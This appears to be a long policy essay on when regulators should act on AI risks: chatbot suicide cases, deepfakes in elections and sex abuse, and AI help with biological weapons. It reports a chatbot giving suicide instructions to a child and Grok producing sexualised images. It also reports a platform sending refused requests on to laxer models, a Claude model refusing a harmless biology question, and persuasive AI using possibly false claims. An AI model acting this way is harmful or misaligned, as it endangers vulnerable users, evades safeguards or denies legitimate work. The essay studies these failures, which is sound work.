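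The figure is also an uncertain count. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are rare, its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and that the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, and two in five of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI adds that later estimates may differ because its methods are changing.

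OpenAI's test results are more useful to a regulator because they describe the chatbot's behaviour. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the GPT-5 model of August 2025 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of cases, and the October update did so in 91%. The score rose from 27% to 92% for other mental health emergencies, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the scores don't give the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI also wrote the standard for judging the responses, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, the August model was already in use when it scored 27% on other mental health emergencies, and OpenAI didn't announce until October that it would add these emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

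### Experiments on loneliness

Researchers can better identify causes by randomly assigning how people use chatbots. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the groups. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

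In one study, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness. Average use was about five minutes a day and the highest was about 28, so the study also can't show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for hours.

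In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference that was still present two weeks after the trial. People in that group also met more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

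This study is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can make people a little lonelier. However, participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study is weaker evidence about companionship, because 84% of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

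*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion use itself, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who kept up intense or intimate use reported lower well-being, which mostly tracked spending less time with others in person. The associations were small, and because use was not randomly assigned, unhappiness may have led people to keep using the chatbot.

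Experiments with companion chatbots have found little effect on users' wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month with an AI that sought a relationship with the user had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, though it briefly improved people's mood. A 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no overall difference in loneliness between people who chatted with a companion and people who played word games.

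None of these experiments could detect an effect on suicide. At roughly the world average of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, there would be about one suicide in every 130 studies that followed 981 people for 28 days. A chatbot could double the suicide risk for a vulnerable minority while barely changing average loneliness. But regulators don't need to settle the average effect before they act on a specific failure. Giving suicide instructions to a child who has said he is suicidal is a defect, whatever the chatbot's effect on other users.

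### What regulators could have known

By the end of 2022, the risk was at stage 3 of the four stages, because chatbots capable of sustained intimate conversation were already available to the public. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the chatbot.

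The date of stage 4 depends on what counts as documented harm. If a family's account is enough, the risk reached stage 4 in March 2023. If the account has to be in a court filing, the date is October 2024. If only a court's finding counts, the risk was still at stage 3 in late 2026. Under all these readings, the risk was present from 2022, so a government did not need to wait for the lawsuits before requiring safeguards.

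Developers held the most informative records because only they could see the conversations, and families often learned of them after a death. If the Raine complaint is right about the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI was detecting self-harm in individual conversations months before it published a first estimate of how common such conversations are. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admits that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

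If a law had required developers from January 2023 to report what SB 243 will require from 2027, a regulator would have learned that suicidal people routinely used chatbots and which companies had no protocol for them. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023. If the share in explicit distress was the same as in 2025, that was about 150,000 people a week, though weaker detection would probably have produced a lower count. The reports would not have shown whether chatbots were causing harm. They would also have missed deaths unless somebody told the company, so the law would have needed a separate way for families and coroners to report them.

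An annual report for 2023 would have come out in 2024, after Juliana Peralta's death but about a year before Adam Raine's. That would have left time to require tests of long conversations, in which OpenAI now says its safeguards could break down. Nobody can know whether such tests would have saved Raine.

Companies still decide most of what outsiders learn. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenage users and said they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media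 said some accounts had been linked for long enough. Such disputes would be easier to settle if companies had to report how many alerts were due, how many they sent and how quickly they sent them.

### People whom chatbots help

Early rules could also have done harm. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey covered people who had stayed with the product and had no comparison group, so these accounts are no better proof of cause than the lawsuits are. But a legislator who takes the families' accounts seriously should do the same with these. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how far chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

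Taking a companion chatbot away can itself be harmful. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research in which Replika users described intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats, lawyers for families suing the company worried about the effect on young users who had become dependent on its chatbots. The trial by Zhao and colleagues offers limited reassurance, because its volunteers mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and had agreed to give it up for money.

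These objections are strongest against a sudden ban. A ban also requires age checks, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that even the narrowed GUARD Act threatens privacy and free expression (The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*). Requiring companies to test crisis responses and report the results would have let every user keep access in 2023. Such a requirement would reduce users' privacy if a company had to scan intimate conversations that it would otherwise ignore, though less so if the company already scans them. If legislators decide to exclude minors, they could phase the change in and require companies to direct dependent users to human help before closing their accounts.

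## Election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something that never happened. The word comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Two years later the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Before the 2024 elections, many of the most prominent warnings about deepfakes concerned politics. The same easily obtained tools could produce both kinds, so both risks already existed. Women had been reporting harm from sexual deepfakes for years, while damage to elections was still largely predicted.

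### What people feared in 2024 and what researchers counted

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and claimed that AI was amplifying it. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a robocall that used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to ask them not to vote in the primary. In May the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, urged regulators to act before the country's general election in July (Horton, *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, 2024).

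The Institute's own findings were less alarming. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the Institute's researchers found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, and limited evidence that AI had kept any candidate from an expected win. But the 112 included elections due later in 2024, which couldn't yet have produced examples, so the 17% share was probably too low.

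After the summer 2024 elections, The Alan Turing Institute concluded that AI content had not meaningfully affected the results in the UK, France or the European Parliament. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the researchers confirmed just 16 viral cases in the UK campaign. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the Institute said this was because false statements by politicians and influencers far outnumbered misleading AI content, and because people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* notes that the US presidential race had far more viral AI disinformation, though the Institute still called the volume moderate.

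In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a worldwide database kept by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. The other 39 included four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or photo editors.

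Kapoor and Narayanan also cite counts of "cheap fakes", which people make by slowing down a video or cutting a word out of it. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI fakes in one collection of misinformation about the US election, and more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh. They conclude that the hard part of political deception is reaching people who are willing to believe it, and that AI doesn't make this cheaper.

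This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do. It depends on the fakes that journalists had found by the end of 2024 and on Kapoor and Narayanan's own cost estimates. They acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries despite covering a longer period.

### The 2026 midterms

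Two years later, American campaigns were using AI much more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle. By the November 2026 midterms, it had identified $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

| Count published or running to | AI ads identified | Spending | Share with an AI label |
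|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| November | nearly 300 | $187 million | less than half |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how the project counts political ads that use AI. Staff follow news reports, search for AI disclaimers and watch for AI visuals in the ads they already track. They miss AI that leaves no visible trace, so the totals are undercounts. The totals also include ads that would fool nobody, such as a video in which the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers stops an out-of-control car with one hand, so they don't measure deception.

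Other ads were closer to what people had feared in 2024. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) describes a realistic scene in which Abdul El-Sayed, Rogers's Democratic opponent, laughs at cards reading "Death to America", and a video in which James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, says things he never said. It also cites an ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few hundred dollars fits a doctored photograph or a recorded voice, but not scenes like these.

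Nobody appears to have measured how many votes the ads moved. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) relies on the opinions of strategists. One said the ads weren't pivotal, and another said he remembered none of them. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but they might have lost by more without the ads. In the Texas Republican primary, Ken Paxton beat Senator John Cornyn after an AI ad showed Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, but that doesn't prove the ad worked. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, treats deceiving voters as a harm in itself. On that view, the risk had reached stage 4, documented harm, whether or not the ads changed any results.

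### State laws and *Kohls v. Bonta*

State legislatures did not wait for such evidence. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections before the 2024 vote, many of them requiring labels (Tuquero, *'Not the AI election'*, 2024). By December 2025, 26 states regulated political deepfakes (Route Fifty, *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025). By the midterms, about 30 did. Congress passed no equivalent. Some state laws also leave large gaps. Wisconsin's, for example, doesn't cover candidates for federal office (Truthout, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*).

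Campaigns seem to have paid little attention to the label laws. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, compared states for Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. He found labels on 29% of AI ads in states with a law and 32% in states without one. Some of the unlabelled ads were legal because they ran before a law took effect or used AI in a way it didn't cover. Tennessee's law, for example, covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates. Campaigns also have a reason to leave labels off, since participants in a 2024 online experiment trusted candidates less when their ads carried an AI disclaimer. As many as 37% didn't remember seeing the disclaimer.

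In September 2024 California enacted two laws that went further than requiring labels. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and AB 2839 let people sue those who distributed it. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued the day the laws were signed, according to *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the platform X were among those who joined the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*. In August 2025 Judge John A. Mendez ruled against both laws, on different grounds.

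Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that Section 230 pre-empts the state law. Judge Mendez therefore didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. He said from the bench that no part of the law could be saved, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

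The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The court found that the law singled out speech by its topic, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it punished a fake that could harm a candidate's prospects but not one that could improve them. Such a law must survive "strict scrutiny", which means that the state must have a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means.

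California passed the first half of that test because Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten the integrity of elections, citing the Biden robocall and expert evidence that they can affect how people vote. The state failed the second half because its law covered any deceptive content "reasonably likely" to do harm, required no actual injury, and let almost anyone who received the content sue. Mendez called this approach "speculative and prophylactic rather than remedial or concrete".

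He also listed narrower options. California could have prohibited demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters. It could have let only harmed candidates sue, or paid for public education. He noted evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok already helped flag misinformation.

AB 2839 addressed tools that were in wide use, but Mendez objected to how much speech it restricted before any harm had occurred. When American legislators write rules on speech, unlike most rules about machines, they may have to define the injury precisely even when the capability plainly exists. The Federal Communications Commission needed no new law to fine the man behind the Biden robocall $6 million, because its existing rules on robocalls applied.

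### Was the election fear imaginary?

The counts from 2024 could be low because researchers missed most of the deepfakes. Databases include only those that somebody noticed, identified as AI and made public. A cloned voice in a phone call to one voter leaves no public post, and a fake that everyone believes is never recorded as one. But researchers are more likely to have missed small deceptions than large ones, because a candidate has a strong reason to expose a fake video that millions of people see.

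Counts could also be low because precautions worked. Within days of the robocall, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. OpenAI prohibited political campaigning with its products and blocked images of real people, and Meta made political advertisers disclose AI use. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University told Tuquero that this attention mattered. If he is right, the warnings helped keep 2024 quiet, so the low counts don't show that they were needless. The state laws probably explain little of it, since the Turing researchers found similarly little effect in Europe, Taiwan and India. Company policies are a more likely explanation because they apply in many countries, but how much they helped is unknown, since there is no 2024 without them for comparison.

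The forecasts also concentrated on fabricated pictures and voices, but AI can persuade people without either. The best measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, which first appeared in June 2026. The paper covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

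The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could donate from a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

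Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage largely to volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so a system might persuade well with false claims.

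A campaign differs from this experiment in several ways. Participants had agreed to chat, while a voter can ignore a text message. They discussed policies, and a shift of a few points on an attitude scale may not change a vote. No opponent used its own AI to argue the other side. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign could get around this decline by starting its conversations in the last week before a vote.

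Kapoor and Narayanan's cost test gives a different result for conversations than it did for fakes. Talking to a million voters for 14 minutes each would take about 233,000 hours. That would cost roughly £33 million at the £140 an hour the canvassers received, and few campaigns could find enough skilled people anyway. AI removes that limit. Their other point still holds, because a campaign must get voters to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, so at least some systems have both the capability and the access.

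The fear about elections therefore had some basis, but the people who voiced it identified the danger better than they predicted its form or timing. AB 2839, one of the laws that followed, applied only to "audio or visual media", so even if it had survived, it would not have covered a chatbot that argued by text. Legislators would find that gap hard to close, because much of what such a chatbot writes may be true and campaigns have a right to argue. Requiring that voters be told they are talking to an AI would restrict less speech than a ban.

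### Sexual deepfakes

An election deepfake does its damage by making voters believe something false. A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, so an AI label helps her very little. It can also harm her without reaching the public, for example if it is shared in a group chat at her school.

Cost also matters more for sexual deepfakes than for election deepfakes. A political campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a photo editor, but that price would have stopped most teenagers who wanted fake nude pictures of a classmate. "Nudify" apps made such pictures cheap or free. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were sceptical about election deepfakes, name non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material among the real dangers of synthetic content.

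In a 2024 study by Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about one in 17 of the teenagers had been a target. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so they miss people who don't know that such images of them exist. The early videos in Deeptrace's count showed almost only women.

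Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in 2019, the same year that Texas passed an early law on election deepfakes. Federal law followed only on 19 May 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

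The Act avoids many of the legal problems that defeated California's election laws. For deepfakes of adults, a prosecutor must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and images of public concern are exempt. Section 230 does not block the Act, because Congress can limit a protection it created. The removal duty is easier to criticise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful material in response to false complaints.

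During the year that the Act gave platforms to prepare, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. This started in late December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't establish which showed real people without their consent, so the number of victims is unknown. On 9 January X let only paying subscribers generate images in replies, and days later it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

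Even if the removal duty had already applied, it would have helped a victim only after she had found her image and reported it. At about 270,000 images a day, victims would have had to do most of the work. A safeguard in the image generator acts earlier, and X's restrictions show that the company could add one within weeks.

The EU has chosen to act at that earlier point. Its Omnibus amendment to the AI Act bans AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, nine years after the first Reddit videos. A ban can change what a company like xAI offers, but it will have less effect on open-weight image models, which people can run on their own computers with the safeguards removed. For images made this way, governments still depend on laws that punish whoever makes or shares them.

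## AI help with biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). No known attacker had used AI in a biological attack. These safeguards came before reports of harm, unlike most safeguards for companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes. The evidence for the biological weapons safeguards is still unclear.

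### What AI adds

People could try to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed, so not all of the danger of bioterrorism can count as a risk from AI. As with election deepfakes, the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning any risk that AI adds.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt an attack over some period, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI. On average, one attack succeeds. If AI raises each person's chance to 0.15%, the average rises to 1.5 attacks, so the marginal risk is half an attack. If AI also encourages another 200 people to try, the average is 1.8 and the marginal risk is 0.8. Researchers can estimate by experiment how AI changes people's chances, at least for part of the work, but not how many people would try.

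Companies and their critics disagree about the size of the marginal risk, often without using the term. In April 2026 biosecurity experts told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, which amounts to saying that the marginal risk was small (SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026)). Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagrees with that kind of argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between typing a question to get a complete answer and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success.

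An uplift trial can test claims about AI help with biological weapons. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their results estimates what AI added. Researchers call this difference "uplift" and often express it as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

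Two early studies, both from January 2024, tested whether AI helped people with written tasks related to biological weapons. At the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues gave 100 people questions about the steps involved in creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among biology experts and by 0.25 points among students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used much weaker models than today's and did not test laboratory work.

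### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of 153 people recruited around Boston, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type not known to cause disease.

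Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions for the laboratory work. The people who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured what the models could contribute and not how well the filters worked.

The main measure was whether people finished the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people had finished with AI and two fewer without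 it, the ratio would have been almost 2.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end, but they come from different calculations.) If 20% of people complete a task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28% would complete it with AI. The interval implies a range from 15%, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 52%.

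The interval is therefore consistent with both no effect and a gain that more than doubles success. Hong and colleagues emphasise that the upper end makes a gain above 2.6-fold unlikely, and Active Site is fairly confident that the effect wasn't large. That is a reasonable reading of the data, but whether a 2.6-fold gain is large depends on what people might do with the skill, and a legislator worried about an epidemic could reasonably call it large.

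The trial was also too small for the success rates it observed. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the observed rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it would probably have found no significant difference even if AI had had that effect.

Some results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished it about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' trust in their models fell over the weeks.

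### Newer models and more skilled users

One explanation for the small gain is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that text can't easily teach. If that were the whole explanation, better models might not change much. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and also found frequent incorrect advice. Their summary chart shows the accuracy of model advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026.

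Better advice would remove one of the barriers that held back participants in 2025, so the trial's results aren't an upper limit on how much 2026 models could help novices. Nobody knows how much of the participants' difficulty came from bad advice and how much from lack of practice, so it's unclear whether a new trial would find a large effect. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

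Written tests are quicker to repeat but provide less evidence about beginners. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, months before the trial found so little effect. Hindustan Times reports that on the same kind of test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored 55–61%. The novices may have used older models, but the gap suggests that they couldn't get all the information the models could provide.

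Experts might get more out of AI than novices by asking better questions and recognising wrong answers. But they also have less to learn, so it is uncertain which group gains more. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger gain among experts than among students, though this could have been chance. Experts also differ so much in skill that it is hard to establish what they could do without AI, according to an online discussion, *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*. One commenter replies that random assignment would solve this with enough participants, perhaps 100.

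In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. A person who completed all five tasks would still have been far from having a weapon.

### How a conditional commitment works

A company can't wait for a trial before every release if each one takes eight weeks to run and half a year to publish. Several companies have instead adopted conditional commitments, which fix in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026), explaining its latest rewrite, described the policy as an attempt to address risks that don't exist when it is written but could emerge quickly.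 These commitments have four steps, illustrated here with the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

1. The company describes a threat. In this case, a person or small group with a basic technical background makes or obtains a known type of weapon and uses it to cause catastrophic harm.
2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which agreed safeguards become due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places it where a model could "significantly help" such people, for example those with an undergraduate science degree.
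3. It tests each new model with written questions, attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, and sometimes trials with novices.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the safeguards fall due. They include filters that check questions and answers, exemptions for vetted researchers, and protection against theft of the model.

The third step often gives an unclear answer, so the commitment also has to specify what happens in that case. Since October 2024, Anthropic has treated a threshold as reached unless its staff can make a positive case that the model is far enough below it. If the rule instead required proof that the model was above the threshold, the same evidence would lead to the opposite result.

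### Decisions without proof

Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025, after publishing an outline of them the previous October. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began putting them in place even though its best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. The safeguards were ready when its staff could not rule out that the next model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard, ASL-2.

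Starting early gave Anthropic time to prepare the filters. If it had begun only after testing Opus 4, it would have had to delay the model or release it without them.

In June, Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that OpenAI had also warned that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI admits that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, and calls the decision precautionary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised this precaution in *Risky Business*.

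By 2026 Anthropic called its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is the threshold described above, for known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. In June Anthropic published a system card, *Claude Fable 5*, for two related models, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The company treated both as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that neither had reached CB-2. But it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, and its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 also treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities.

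Anthropic words its claims carefully, because treating a model as having a capability does not show that the model has it. In February 2026 the company said that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests weren't enough to argue that the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and complained that more powerful models were available by the time a laboratory trial ended.

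This uncertainty makes the risk hard to place in the four stages. If the models can't give a novice enough help, the risk from novices is still at stage 1. If they can, the filters hold it at stage 2 by blocking the dangerous answers. Somebody who got past the filters and had a laboratory and materials would move it to stage 3. The safeguards make sense mainly because the companies can't tell which of these descriptions is correct.

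### Are the safeguards worth their cost?

The case for acting on such weak evidence is that a company can relax an unnecessary filter within days, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Anthropic also says that introducing ASL-3 put a reasonable burden on its operations, though this counts only the burden on the company itself.

Safeguards against biological misuse can also affect researchers. In September 2026, a researcher asked two Claude models and several open-weight models a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds while all the others answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and the older Claude Opus 5 75%. The test shows that a legitimate user can be refused an answer that is freely available elsewhere. It used only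 one question and one judge, and because the question was harmless, it doesn't show how much help open-weight models would give an attacker.

One company's filters can't control the help available from other companies' models, so attackers can also go elsewhere. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) covers five cases in which Anthropic suspected that users' work could support biological weapons. In one, the users reached Claude through another company's platform, which automatically sent any request that Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards. In another, filters kept a researcher studying bird flu away from Anthropic's more capable models. The researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated provided only limited uplift. The filters seem to have reduced the help that Claude gave.

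Protection against biological attacks depends on wider measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, as well as on safeguards in AI models. The danger may come less from chatbots than from specialised models trained on genetic data. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but thinks that specialised models could change this (enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). A threshold adopted only by the large chatbot companies would not cover a small laboratory's specialised model.

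### Companies that grade themselves

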